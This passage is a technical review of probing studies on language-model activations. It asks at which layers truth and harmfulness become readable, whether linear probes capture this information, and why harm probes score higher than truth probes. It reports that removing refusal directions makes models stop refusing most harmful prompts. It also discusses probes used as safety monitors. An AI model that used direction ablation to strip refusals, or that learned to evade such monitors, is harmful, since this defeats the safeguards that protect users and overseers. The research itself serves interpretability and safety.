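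Every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request had any final punctuation, so a classifier that checked only for this had an AUROC above 0.99. This is an extreme example of the clues that sceptics worry about. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before fitting any probe, but differences in wording between the two datasets would have remained.

### The layer profiles side by side

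All the probes in this table are linear. Depth is the best layer's number divided by the number of layers.

| Study | Model | Label | Token | Probe | Peak depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Facts** | | | | | | |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Known or unknown fact | Template's last | Ridge regression | 50% | AUROC 0.953 |
| Aijaz and colleagues | Gemma-4-12B | Known or unknown fact | Template's last | Ridge regression | 69% | AUROC 0.923 |
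| Aijaz and colleagues | Gemma-4-31B | Known or unknown fact | Template's last | Ridge regression | 65% | AUROC 0.890 |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Instructed "True" or "False" | Last before the answer | Logistic regression | About 44% | Accuracy (plotted) |
| Long and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | Instructed "True" or "False" | Last before the answer | Logistic regression | About 50% | Accuracy (plotted) |
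| Hong and colleagues | Six models, 1.5–70B | Truth of supplied information | Last of the prompt | Logistic regression | Middle to late | Accuracy often above 90% |
| **Safety** | | | | | | |
| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Harmful text | Average of all | Logistic regression | Middle | F1 about 79% |
| Sim and Park | Nine models, 1–70B | Unsafe prompt | Last of the prompt | Logistic regression | Nearly flat to the end | AUROC 0.941 (last layer 0.933) |
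| Llorente-Saguer | Four models, 0.5–1B | Harmful request | Template's last | Optimised direction | 50–75% | AUROC 0.988–0.999 |
| Llorente-Saguer | Four models, 0.5–1B | Harmful request | Maximum over the request | Optimised direction | 44–83% | AUROC 0.982–0.996 |

Studies most consistently find that, for both factual and safety content, a probe somewhat past the middle of a model does about as well as one at any other layer. The last layer is usually no better and sometimes worse. Exceptions include the tuned Qwen3.5-9B that Uehara and colleagues probed, where accuracy on harm categories was highest at layer 30 of 32.

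The effect of model size is less consistent. Aijaz and colleagues found lower peak AUROCs in larger models and suggest that larger models' knowledge is harder to read with a linear probe. In Sim and Park's study, the best single layer performed as well or better as size increased within each of the three families. These results need not conflict, since one concerns facts and the other harm. But Aijaz and colleagues had only three models, each with its own set of known facts, so the decline may have little to do with size.

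None of these six studies probes both factual and safety content. Du and colleagues found truth and refusal directions in the same Llama models, but they took the truth directions from layer 12 alone, so the two cannot be compared across layers.

The closest comparison comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which several groups probed separately near the end of the prompt. Known facts were easiest to read at layer 16, while Sim and Park's probes for unsafe prompts did as well at the last layer as at their best layer. Lee and colleagues' harm probes already reached 0.958 at layer 9. Harm may become readable earlier, but the harm datasets may also contain easier clues. A fair test would use one model, one token and one type of probe, with harmful and factual examples that are equally hard to classify from their wording.

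### Why the best layer differs between studies

When a curve is nearly flat, random error determines where it peaks. If ten layers are equally good and their measurement errors are independent and similar in size, each has a one in ten chance of scoring highest. Llorente-Saguer chose layers using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. At an AUROC of 0.98, the sampling error for a set of that size is about 0.014 by a standard formula, which is larger than the average difference between the best and last layers in Sim and Park's study. Errors at different layers are correlated because they come from the same prompts, so comparisons between layers are more precise than they would be if the errors were independent. Still, 100 prompts are too few to reliably distinguish layers whose true scores differ by a few thousandths.

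Easy datasets flatten the curve further. Wang and colleagues' first-layer probes did so well on familiar datasets that later layers had almost no room to improve. Harder data can also change which layer performs best. In Llama-3.1-8B, the layer that Sim and Park selected on all seven benchmarks tied with the last layer overall, but the last layer scored higher on the three hardest, 0.888 against 0.875.

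The token matters because information reaches different positions at different depths. An average over all tokens contains the words of the prompt from the embedding onwards, so a probe can use vocabulary immediately. The template's last token has to receive everything through attention. One might therefore expect later peaks at the template's last token, but Llorente-Saguer's tuned models show no such rule:

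| Model | Maximum over the request | Request's last token, no template | Template's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75% | 67% | 75% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44% | 38% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 58% | 62% | 58% |

Probing at the template moves the peak to a later layer in Llama and an earlier one in Qwen2.5. The AUROCs are all between 0.958 and 0.999, so some of the variation is probably noise. At the same layer, the direction from the maximum over the request and the one from the template's last token were about 73 degrees apart on average, so two studies that both report harmfulness "at layer 12" may have found almost unrelated directions.

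The choice of label can also shift the curve, because some labels require more processing than others. A model may need only the name to recognise that it is unfamiliar. It has to connect two names to judge whether a city is in a country, and combine two such results to judge two claims joined by "and". Llama's peak moved from layer 14 to layer 16 on Long and colleagues' more complex statements, which fits this explanation, although a two-layer shift on a flat curve is weak evidence.

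The scoring rule can also affect the layers at which content appears readable. In all three versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llorente-Saguer's linear probes for harm fell below an AUROC of 0.80 between layers 2 and 20, while a score based on the angle between the activation and a fitted direction stayed above 0.95. The angle ignores the activation's length, whereas large differences in length may have dominated the linear scores. The linear probes alone would have suggested that harm becomes readable near the end of this model, although the angle-based score showed it was readable almost throughout.

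For these reasons, the range of layers that score within the margin of error of the best layer is more informative than the best layer alone. The first layer in that range would also be a better estimate of where the content becomes readable, since scores can peak many layers after probes first work well.

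## Whether a linear probe captures all the readable information

Most layer profiles come from linear probes, which miss any distinction that requires a curved boundary. Researchers check for such distinctions by training a nonlinear probe on the same activations. A better result from the nonlinear probe doesn't establish that the model encodes the property nonlinearly, though researchers often conclude this, because the linear probe may have been a poor one or the nonlinear probe may have computed the property itself from simpler features.

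### A poor linear probe

Suppose the activations have two coordinates. The class means differ by 1 in the first coordinate and not at all in the second. Within each class, both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

A difference-of-means probe ignores the second coordinate and reaches a d' of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. LDA's weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), so it subtracts 0.9 times the second coordinate from the first. The second coordinate doesn't separate the classes by itself, but it predicts most of the noise in the first. Subtracting it cuts the variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the means 1 apart:

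d' = 1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.29

The best linear probe reaches an AUROC of about 0.95. If the classes are Gaussian, no classifier can do better, because the best boundary is flat. An MLP with enough data would also reach about 0.95. A researcher who compared the MLP only with the difference of means would see a lead of 0.19 and might wrongly credit it to nonlinear structure.

### A probe that computes the answer

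Now suppose the two coordinates, a and b, are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label is their product:

z = ab

Each class has a mean of zero in both coordinates, so the difference of means and LDA have nothing to work with. Other weights don't help. Leaving out the offset, a linear probe gives the positive examples scores of ±(w₁ + w₂) and the negative ones ±(w₁ − w₂). Both sets are symmetric around zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 for any weights. An MLP needs only two hidden units:

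ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(−a − b) − 1 = |a + b| − 1 = ab

Linear probes could read a and b perfectly here, but not their product. If a later layer multiplied a and b and wrote the product into the residual stream, a linear probe could read it there. The MLP probe's success therefore doesn't show that the model has computed the product, because the probe may have done the multiplication itself.

### Linear probes on supplied answers

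In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) make the most detailed case for linear probes on factual content. They probed the last-token activations of the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on three datasets with both factual and false answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine model-dataset pairs.

| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.834 |
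| Difference of means plus four other directions | 0.891 |
| Shrinkage LDA | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty on large weights | 0.952 |
| MLP with 256 hidden units | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing the mean difference | 0.499 |

Shrinkage LDA pulls the estimated covariance matrix towards a simpler one, which reduces errors when there are few examples. It closed 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the best logistic regression. As in the first example, most of the improvement came from a better flat boundary. The MLP was within 0.002 of the best linear probe in all nine cases, and averaging linear probes from the five best layers added only 0.002.

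Lee and colleagues also emphasise the last row, where detection falls to chance. This drop was inevitable because removing the mean difference leaves the two classes with the same mean, so every linear probe gives them the same average score. Removing the first coordinate in the first example has the same effect, even though the second coordinate had raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. The result therefore doesn't show that one direction holds all the information. Training an MLP on what was left would be a better test for nonlinear structure.

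It is also unclear how much of the 0.952 reflects truth. Answer length alone gave an AUROC of at most 0.61, but the controls didn't include a classifier that uses the words of the answers. The models' own true-or-false judgments averaged only 0.66, so the probes may have used differences in how the true and false answers were written. But wording alone wouldn't easily explain why pushing Qwen's activations along the direction made its answers on one of the datasets less truthful, and removing the direction made them more truthful.

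### Nonlinear probes on generated answers

Bhandari and colleagues found that MLP probes clearly outperformed linear ones. Their probes judged whether the "True" or "False" added after each of the model's answers was accurate. On new TriviaQA questions, LDA was the best linear probe in all three tuned models, but it did worse than the MLP.

| Tuned model | LDA | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.711 | 0.759 |
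| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.610 | 0.687 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.632 | 0.732 |

They knew of Lee and colleagues' argument and tested whether a poor covariance estimate could explain the gap. For Llama, fitting LDA to all 1.2 million training examples instead of 20,000 raised AUROC from 0.557 to 0.610, closing 41% of the gap to the MLP. For Qwen, it raised AUROC from 0.599 to 0.632, closing 25% of the gap. Shrinkage then improved AUROC by at most 0.01. So a poor estimate explained part of the original gap, but not the part that remains in the table.

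The MLPs also beat the best linear probe in five of six tests on two other question sets, by 0.01 to 0.09. In the sixth, Qwen on PopQA, the MLP scored 0.573 and the linear difference-of-means probe scored 0.672. That linear probe had scored only 0.541 on the TriviaQA validation data, so its success on PopQA is hard to interpret.

### Why the two results differ

Instruction tuning probably isn't the reason. When Lee and colleagues repeated the comparison on tuned models, logistic regression averaged 0.957 and the MLP 0.950. Model size doesn't seem to be the reason either, since their linear probes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, the two models Bhandari and colleagues used. But Lee and colleagues didn't report MLP results for those two, so a small nonlinear advantage is still possible.

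The source of the answers may matter more. In a pilot test on the tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Lee and colleagues took the direction that separated supplied answers and applied it to answers the model had written. AUROC fell to 0.477, and the directions for the two kinds of answer were almost at right angles. Their results on supplied answers are therefore weak evidence about generated ones. The amount of data also differed. Their largest dataset had 20,000 examples, which may be too few for an MLP to learn a subtle curve in thousands of dimensions.

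But the likeliest explanation is the label. Let c be +1 if the model's answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and let t be +1 for the added word "True" and −1 for "False". The added word is accurate when c and t match, so the label is

z = ct

This is the product from the second example. If the activations encoded only two things, correctness along one direction and the added word along another, every linear probe would score 0.5, and an MLP could score as well as the correctness signal allowed. The linear probes scored above 0.5, so the models seem to have already partly computed whether the word was accurate. The MLP could outscore them by computing the product itself, so its lead doesn't show that correctness is encoded nonlinearly.

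Neither team has tested this explanation, although Bhandari and colleagues mention that their MLPs might perform such an operation. A simple test would use only the examples with "True" added, because their label is just correctness and no multiplication is needed. If the MLP still beat a well-fitted linear probe, correctness itself would probably have a nonlinear component.

The same problem makes the balanced labels a weaker control for wording in the nonlinear probes that did best. Suppose 70% of short answers are right and 70% of long answers are wrong. A probe could then be 70% accurate by accepting "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones. A linear probe can't apply this rule from length and the added word alone, because the rule needs their product, but an MLP can.

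### How many directions a signal needs

Bhandari and colleagues also tested how many dimensions the signal takes up in Gemma. They retrained the MLP on only the k directions in which the activations were largest overall. With 64 of the 2,304 directions, the MLP kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA but only 56% on PopQA. On PopQA, the MLP needed 256 directions to keep all of its above-chance AUROC, and with 16 its score was no longer significant.

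The directions with the most variation need not be the ones that separate the classes, so this doesn't mean that correctness occupies 256 dimensions. In the first example, the activations vary most along (1, 1), but keeping only that direction gives an AUROC of 0.64, while the discarded direction, (1, −1), gives 0.94. If a single useful direction is a mixture of many low-variance ones, a researcher who adds directions in order of variance will need many of them to recover it.

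Lee and colleagues found that logistic regression on the 100 highest-variance directions averaged 0.929, while five directions chosen to track the label gave 0.941.

Needing several directions is also different from being nonlinear. Adding up the scores of several linear probes just produces another linear probe:

c₁(w₁ · x) + c₂(w₂ · x) = (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂) · x

If the rule instead flags an input when any one of the linear scores is high, the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle, as in Uehara and colleagues' harm classifiers. A single linear probe could therefore do badly on a mixed dataset even if each kind of example in it were linearly separable from the rest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) treats the number of boundaries and the choice of features as separate design choices, comparing one boundary with 16 on either the raw activations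 or nonlinear features of them.

Something similar may happen with factual content. Lee and colleagues found that the mean differences from their three datasets had an average cosine similarity of about 0.12. Each dataset had a good linear probe, but the probes pointed in nearly unrelated directions. One linear probe could still serve all three datasets, but it would separate the classes less well. For example, if three directions are at right angles, each with a d' of 1.5 and equal noise, their sum has a d' of 0.87 on each dataset, and AUROC falls from 0.86 to 0.73.

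Lee and colleagues think the datasets contain different types of false answer, each with its own direction. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA by topic and found that the directions from the two halves had a similarity of 0.85. But both halves have the same format and source, so the similarity could instead reflect how the dataset was written.

### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from employment scams to racial hatred, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes read the output of each layer's attention block, which gave slightly better results than the residual stream. Each probe used tokens from ten harmful prompts and ten harmless Alpaca prompts. The average AUROC was about 0.97.

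To see how many directions the probes shared, they stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅₅. The effective rank is the smallest m for which

(σ₁² + … + σₘ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ₅₅²) ≥ 0.95

A single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total at every layer except the second-to-last. If the vectors have equal length and are all equally similar, this requires a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between every pair. The probes for scams and hatred were nearly identical.

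The shared direction might represent harm in general, or it might reflect a difference in style, because all the harmful prompts came from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another. Any difference in style between the two datasets would push all 55 probes in the same direction, and some results suggest that this happened. The weapons probe gave its highest scores to words that included "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on HarmBench and on school mathematics problems, the average accuracy was only 65%, even though the two kinds of text are very different. The probes' small deviations from the shared direction also didn't group by broader category of harm.

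In another test, Shah and colleagues removed each probe's weight vector from the activations and trained a new linear probe on what remained. The new probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.96. Since these probes were also linear, the result shows only that more than one flat boundary can separate these prompts. Their suggestion that the harm categories may therefore have a nonlinear representation doesn't follow.

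Detection barely changed here, while Lee and colleagues' probes fell to chance after a similar removal, because the two experiments removed different directions. Lee and colleagues removed the mean difference, which makes the class means coincide. Removing a trained probe's weights, as was done here, usually leaves the means some distance apart. In the first example, removing the LDA direction leaves an AUROC of 0.63, and removing the mean difference leaves 0.5. With thousands of dimensions and only 20 prompts per probe, far more directions can separate the examples.

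### Eleven kinds of refusal

Refusal directions vary much more. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 of them by difference of means, in chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some came from harmful requests, and others from requests that a model might decline for other reasons, such as lacking the necessary information or ability. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 that didn't.

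In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. If every pair among the 11 directions had a similarity of 0.5, one shared direction would account for 55% of the total by Shah and colleagues' measure, and the effective rank would be 10. The safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals over missing information or ability.

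Yet adding any of the directions to the activations had much the same effect on how often the models refused, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. At the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of those it should answer, whichever direction Joad and colleagues added. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but the pattern was the same at lower strengths. The replies differed mainly in style. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human, while the one from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

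Removing the directions had less uniform effects. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing. The mixed direction came from prompts of all 11 kinds.

| Model | Removing one kind's direction | Removing the mixed direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0–14 | 81 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14–39 | 70 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 1–74 | 87 |

A simple linear account can explain why the mixed direction works so much better. Suppose each refusal direction is the sum of a shared part and an equally long part specific to that kind of refusal, and that the specific parts are at right angles to each other and to the shared part. Any two directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and removing one of them leaves 71% of the shared part's length in the activations. Averaging all 11 directions shrinks the specific parts relative to the shared part, so removing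 the average leaves only 29%.

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found further evidence that different kinds of refusal share part of their representation. A small core of features was active across many kinds of refusal, and other features appeared in only one or a few. These findings are compatible with linear encoding, because a linear probe could detect refusal in general from the shared part, and other linear probes could tell the kinds apart.

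### Polynomial probes for harmful prompts

The best direct test of curved boundaries for safety content comes from Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*. They started from a linear probe and added higher powers of the activations:

s(x) = b + w · x + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · x)ᵏ

Here k runs from 2 to 5, and r runs over 64 learned directions for each power. The squared terms include products of pairs of coordinates, so this probe could solve the second example exactly. Training adds one power at a time and keeps the earlier terms fixed, so dropping all the higher powers leaves the original linear probe.

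The probes classified prompts from WildGuardMix, a large dataset with many disguised attacks, using the average activation over each prompt's tokens. The table gives F1 scores on the test set as percentages. Two of the four models are base models.

| Model | Linear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, instruction-tuned | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| gpt-oss-20b, reasoning model | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
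| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, base | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear one in every model, but only by 0.04 to 1.35 points. With about 1,700 test prompts, the sampling error of a single score is around 0.8 points, although a comparison of two probes on the same prompts has less error. For Qwen, the polynomial probe beat the linear one by 1.85 points on validation data taken from the training set but by almost nothing on the test set, so some of what it learned was specific to the training data.

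Changing the layer could matter as much as changing the type of probe. At layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, adding polynomial terms to the probe raised F1 from 84.10 to 84.94, but a plain linear probe at layer 10 scored 85.23.

The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. In Gemma, the polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on requests for private information about individuals, and on those involving stereotypes and discrimination. It also transferred better to ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, where it caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of the others. The linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Moving the linear probe's threshold couldn't have produced both improvements, because lowering it to catch more toxic prompts can't reduce the number of harmless prompts flagged.

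A linear probe does miss some readable information about harm, at least in this model, but each kind of harm may still be encoded linearly. WildGuardMix gives one label to many kinds of harmful request. If each kind had its own direction, labeling a request harmful when it scores high along any of them would require a nonlinear boundary, which a polynomial could approximate. That would also explain why the gains were concentrated in a few categories. Oldfield and colleagues didn't compare their polynomial with a set of separate linear probes for the different kinds of harm, which would be the natural way to test this.

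## Why harmful requests separate more cleanly than true and false statements

Probes usually score higher on harmful requests than on factual content, and the difference can be large when AUROC is converted to d'. In all 138 fine-tuned models that Cao and colleagues tested, probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987, or a d' of about 4.3. Lee, Seo and Lim's best linear probes averaged an AUROC of 0.952 on supplied true and false answers, a d' of about 2.4. The main probe that Bhandari and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B to predict whether the model's own answers were correct reached 0.76, a d' of about 1.0.

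These figures come from different models, tokens and datasets, so they are only a rough guide. The first is also imprecise as a d' because it depends on a small number of misranked pairs. Cao and colleagues scored 288 requests of each kind, giving 82,944 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9987 means the probe misranks about 108 of them. The d' would be 4.7 with 41 misranked pairs and 4.1 with 166.

The dataset matters about as much as the kind of content. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) probed three tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of supplied answers. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports a much lower score for a single direction on answers to ARC-Challenge science exam questions.

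| What the probe separates | Study | AUROC | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests, familiar sources | Cao and colleagues | 0.9987 or more | 4.3 or more |
| Harmful and ordinary requests, unseen sources | Cao and colleagues | 0.83–0.96 | 1.3–2.5 |
| Harmful requests and harmless ones that look harmful, unseen sources | Cao and colleagues | 0.67–0.93 | 0.6–2.1 |
| True and false statements that differ in one word or name | Aiersilan | 0.998–1.00 | 4.1 or more |
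| Right and wrong answers, with a supporting passage (HaluEval) | Aiersilan | 0.997–0.998 | 3.9–4.1 |
| True and false claims (FEVER) | Aiersilan | 0.921–0.960 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Right and plausible wrong answers (TruthfulQA) | Aiersilan | 0.904–0.915 | 1.8–1.9 |
| Right and wrong exam answers (ARC-Challenge) | *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* | 0.693 | 0.7 |
| The model's own right and wrong answers (TriviaQA) | Bhandari and colleagues | 0.687–0.759 | 0.7–1.0 |

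Aiersilan's figures are probably a little too high, because each is the best result from about 30 layers on a test set of about 80 examples. But the large gap is mostly between easy harm datasets and difficult factual ones. On unseen sources, harmful requests separate from harmless ones no better than true claims separate from false ones in FEVER.

### Four explanations

Researchers could test four explanations for the gap by making the test sets harder, since each predicts a different result.

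| Explanation | Harder test | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests differ in topic and vocabulary | Use harmless requests with the same alarming words | Harm scores fall sharply |
| The model has to retrieve a fact before it can judge a statement | Use facts the model doesn't know, or probe early layers | Truth scores fall to near chance |
| "Correct" covers many unrelated relations, while harmful requests all lead to refusal | Test on new relations and new kinds of harm, and compare base with tuned models | Truth scores fall more than harm scores, and tuning greatly improves harm scores |
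| People can judge harm from the text, but correctness depends on the world | Use borderline requests that people have labelled | Harm scores fall as the labels become less certain |

### Topic and vocabulary

Wang and colleagues found that word counts are enough to separate many harmful requests from harmless ones. But word counts can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Spain" in a balanced dataset.

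This explanation has the best support, because harm scores fall when the vocabulary is better matched. Cao and colleagues' probes dropped from a d' of at least 4.3 to between 0.6 and 2.1 on unseen requests when the harmless ones looked harmful. Tsatsos also found that probes flagged many harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. But the source and the vocabulary changed together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

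Probes can also detect loaded words earlier in training than meanings that depend on context. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) probed checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. Sentences that differed in one morally loaded word, such as "betrayed" instead of "greeted", began to separate by step 1,000. When the difference depended on how mild words combined, as in giving bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger, the sentences began to separate at about step 5,000.

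But true and false statements can separate well even when their wording is similar. In Aiersilan's nearly identical pairs, they separated almost perfectly. The pairs covered only capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planetary orbits, so the result may not extend to less familiar facts.

### Retrieving the fact

A model can't judge whether Paris is in Spain from the words alone. It needs to know where Paris is. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that a transformer's MLP blocks retrieve such facts by working as a memory of keys and values:

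MLP(x) = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

Here x is the vector entering the block, and f is the block's activation function. Each key kᵢ responds to a pattern in the input, such as "The capital city of France is", and its value vᵢ adds associated information, such as a representation of Paris. In 2022, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to look for the layers that do this in GPT-2 XL, an older base model. They corrupted a prompt's subject with noise, then tested which restored activations brought back the correct answer. Restoring the original outputs of middle-layer MLP blocks at the subject's last token did the most to recover it.

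If tuned models retrieve facts in a similar way, truth should become readable only around the middle layers. Harm could become readable earlier, once attention brings the request's words to the token that the probe reads. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) measures how much each attention or MLP update improves the separation of harmful and harmless prompts, and finds that early attention already improves it. Llorente-Saguer's LDA probes for harmful requests exceeded an AUROC of 0.92 from early layers onwards in three of the four model families tested. Both results fit the explanation, but early attention also carries the vocabulary that sceptics worry about.

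*The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) found that Llama models' middle layers contain facts about chemical elements even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. Lei and Cooper trained linear probes to predict an element's group in the periodic table. Up to the middle layers, the probes did about as well on prompts about the element's atomic number as on prompts about its group. In later layers, they did much worse on the atomic-number prompts, as if the model had retrieved several facts and then kept the one it needed. But each element appeared in 11 phrasings, so unless all phrasings of an element were in the same split, either training or test, a probe could have partly memorised the elements.

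The explanation also predicts that a probe will be unable to tell true statements from false ones when the model cannot work out the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) tests this with a puzzle in which an ant moves around a grid and a proposed answer gives its final position. A control given only the proposed answers scored exactly 0.5, so the answers alone don't reveal which are correct. A probe scored 0.58 on paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its steps, and 0.70 on shorter paths, which the model could partly follow. These results support the prediction, although the puzzle involves calculation instead of recall.

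Gaps in knowledge could produce a large difference by themselves. Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts in a test. A probe gives known truths a high score, known falsehoods a low score, and everything else the same score in between. It then ranks a true and a false statement correctly unless the model knows neither, in which case it has to guess:

AUROC = 1 − (1 − k)² / 2

A model that knew 69% of the facts would reach 0.952, and one that knew 31% would reach 0.76. Missing knowledge could therefore have caused the scores at the start of this section even with a perfect probe, though this doesn't show that it did. Scoring a truth probe separately on facts the model knows and facts it doesn't would test this directly. A matching test for harm would use requests whose danger depends on an obscure fact, such as what an unfamiliar chemical does.

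### How a truth direction can form

To judge a statement, the model has to retrieve the relevant fact and compare it with the statement. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed how training to predict text could produce this comparison and make its result readable by a linear probe.

One hypothesis is that tracking truth helps models predict text because false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, 2.1% of the event mentions that annotators labeled with certainty were false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore adjust its predictions about the next statement.

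To study this, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of four tokens:

x, y, x′, y′

Here x and x′ are subjects, such as countries, and y and y′ are attributes, such as capitals. In a share ρ of the sequences both attributes are correct, and in the rest both are random. A model that can tell whether y is correct will predict y′ better. With many possible attributes, the gain approaches

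H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

This is one bit when half the sequences are true, but only 0.15 bits when 2.1% are false, as in the news articles. The gain would be even smaller in real text, because falsehoods cluster only weakly. Topic and vocabulary help predict almost every later word, so training probably favors representing what a request is about much more strongly than whether a statement is true.

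The simplest version of the mechanism has one layer. Let g(x) be the correct attribute for subject x, and let g⁻¹(y) be the subject to which attribute y belongs. Each subject and attribute has an input vector e and an output vector u, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. With the learned strengths set to 1, a token that attends to both x and y receives

ζ = −e(x) + e(g⁻¹(y)) + u(g(x)) − u(y)

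If the statement is true, y = g(x), so the terms cancel and ζ is zero. If it is false, four different vectors remain and ζ has length 2. A linear probe can't use this difference in length yet, because the remaining vectors point in different directions for different statements.

The model then applies layer normalisation, which rescales every vector to the same length, taken here as 1. Suppose the vector also contains a fixed part of length 1, at right angles to ζ. After rescaling, this part still has length 1 in a true statement but shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, in a false one. A linear probe can detect that difference. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without the normalisation, no linear probe could separate true from false at the attribute token in their one-layer model.

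The small transformers memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. Pythia-6.9B, a base model trained on ordinary text, showed the same pattern more gradually. The probe in this table predicts whether the preceding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC for truth of the context |
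|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.831 |

The truth signal in Pythia grew as the model learned more facts, which fits the retrieval explanation. But Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that layer normalisation produced this signal, which built up gradually over many layers. Their mechanism is therefore one way a truth direction can form, but it may not be how large models form one.

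### Many relations and one refusal

Being the capital of a country and being the author of a book have little in common, so a probe for "correct" may have to combine many different comparisons. If that lowers its score, truth should separate better within a single relation. Ravfogel and colleagues tested statements about which language a person speaks in Llama-3-8B, and a linear classifier was over 95% accurate in the middle and last layers. For two Gaussian classes with equal spread and a threshold halfway between them,

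accuracy = Φ(d' / 2)

so 95% corresponds to a d' of about 3.3. This is higher than the 2.4 for Lee, Seo and Lim's more varied answers, as the explanation predicts, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

Harm is also a varied category, yet Shah and colleagues found no significant differences in average score between their probes for 55 kinds of harm. On the residual stream, these probes averaged an AUROC of about 0.88, equivalent to a d' of only 1.7. The direction the probes shared could come from writing style as easily as from a shared consequence.

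Refusal training can explain only a small part of the gap. If it created the shared direction, tuned models would separate harmful requests much better than base models, and they don't. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) compares base and tuned versions of two small Qwen models and reports AUROCs 0.015 and 0.017 higher for the base versions. Editing the tuned models to stop them refusing changed AUROC by at most 0.005. Lee, Lee and colleagues found that tuning improved separation in larger models, but only by about 0.03 to 0.04.

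Tests on new datasets don't clearly support the explanation either. Bhandari and colleagues trained conventional probes on TriviaQA to predict from the last token of Gemma's answers whether they were right. The probes' d' fell from 1.0 on TriviaQA to 0.6 on HaluEval and 0.1 on PopQA. With the added "True" or "False" and balanced labels, d' fell only from 1.0 to 0.9 on HaluEval and 0.6 on PopQA. Part of the original loss therefore probably came from misleading clues in the answers rather than differences between relations, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. Cao and colleagues' harm probes lost more d' on new sources than either kind of probe did here.

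### What the labels measure

Someone can usually label a request as harmful just by reading it, while a correctness label depends on facts outside the text. This gives factual datasets more ways to be wrong. Suppose a share ε of the labels in each class is wrong at random. A detector that perfectly tracks the real property then reaches only

AUROC = (1 − ε)² + ε(1 − ε) = 1 − ε

With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect detector scores 0.95, about the same as Lee, Seo and Lim's probes. For it to score 0.9987, no more than 0.13% of labels could be wrong. People are unlikely to agree that closely about borderline requests. Cao and colleagues' labels may be this consistent because they record which dataset a request came from, and the datasets contain few borderline cases.

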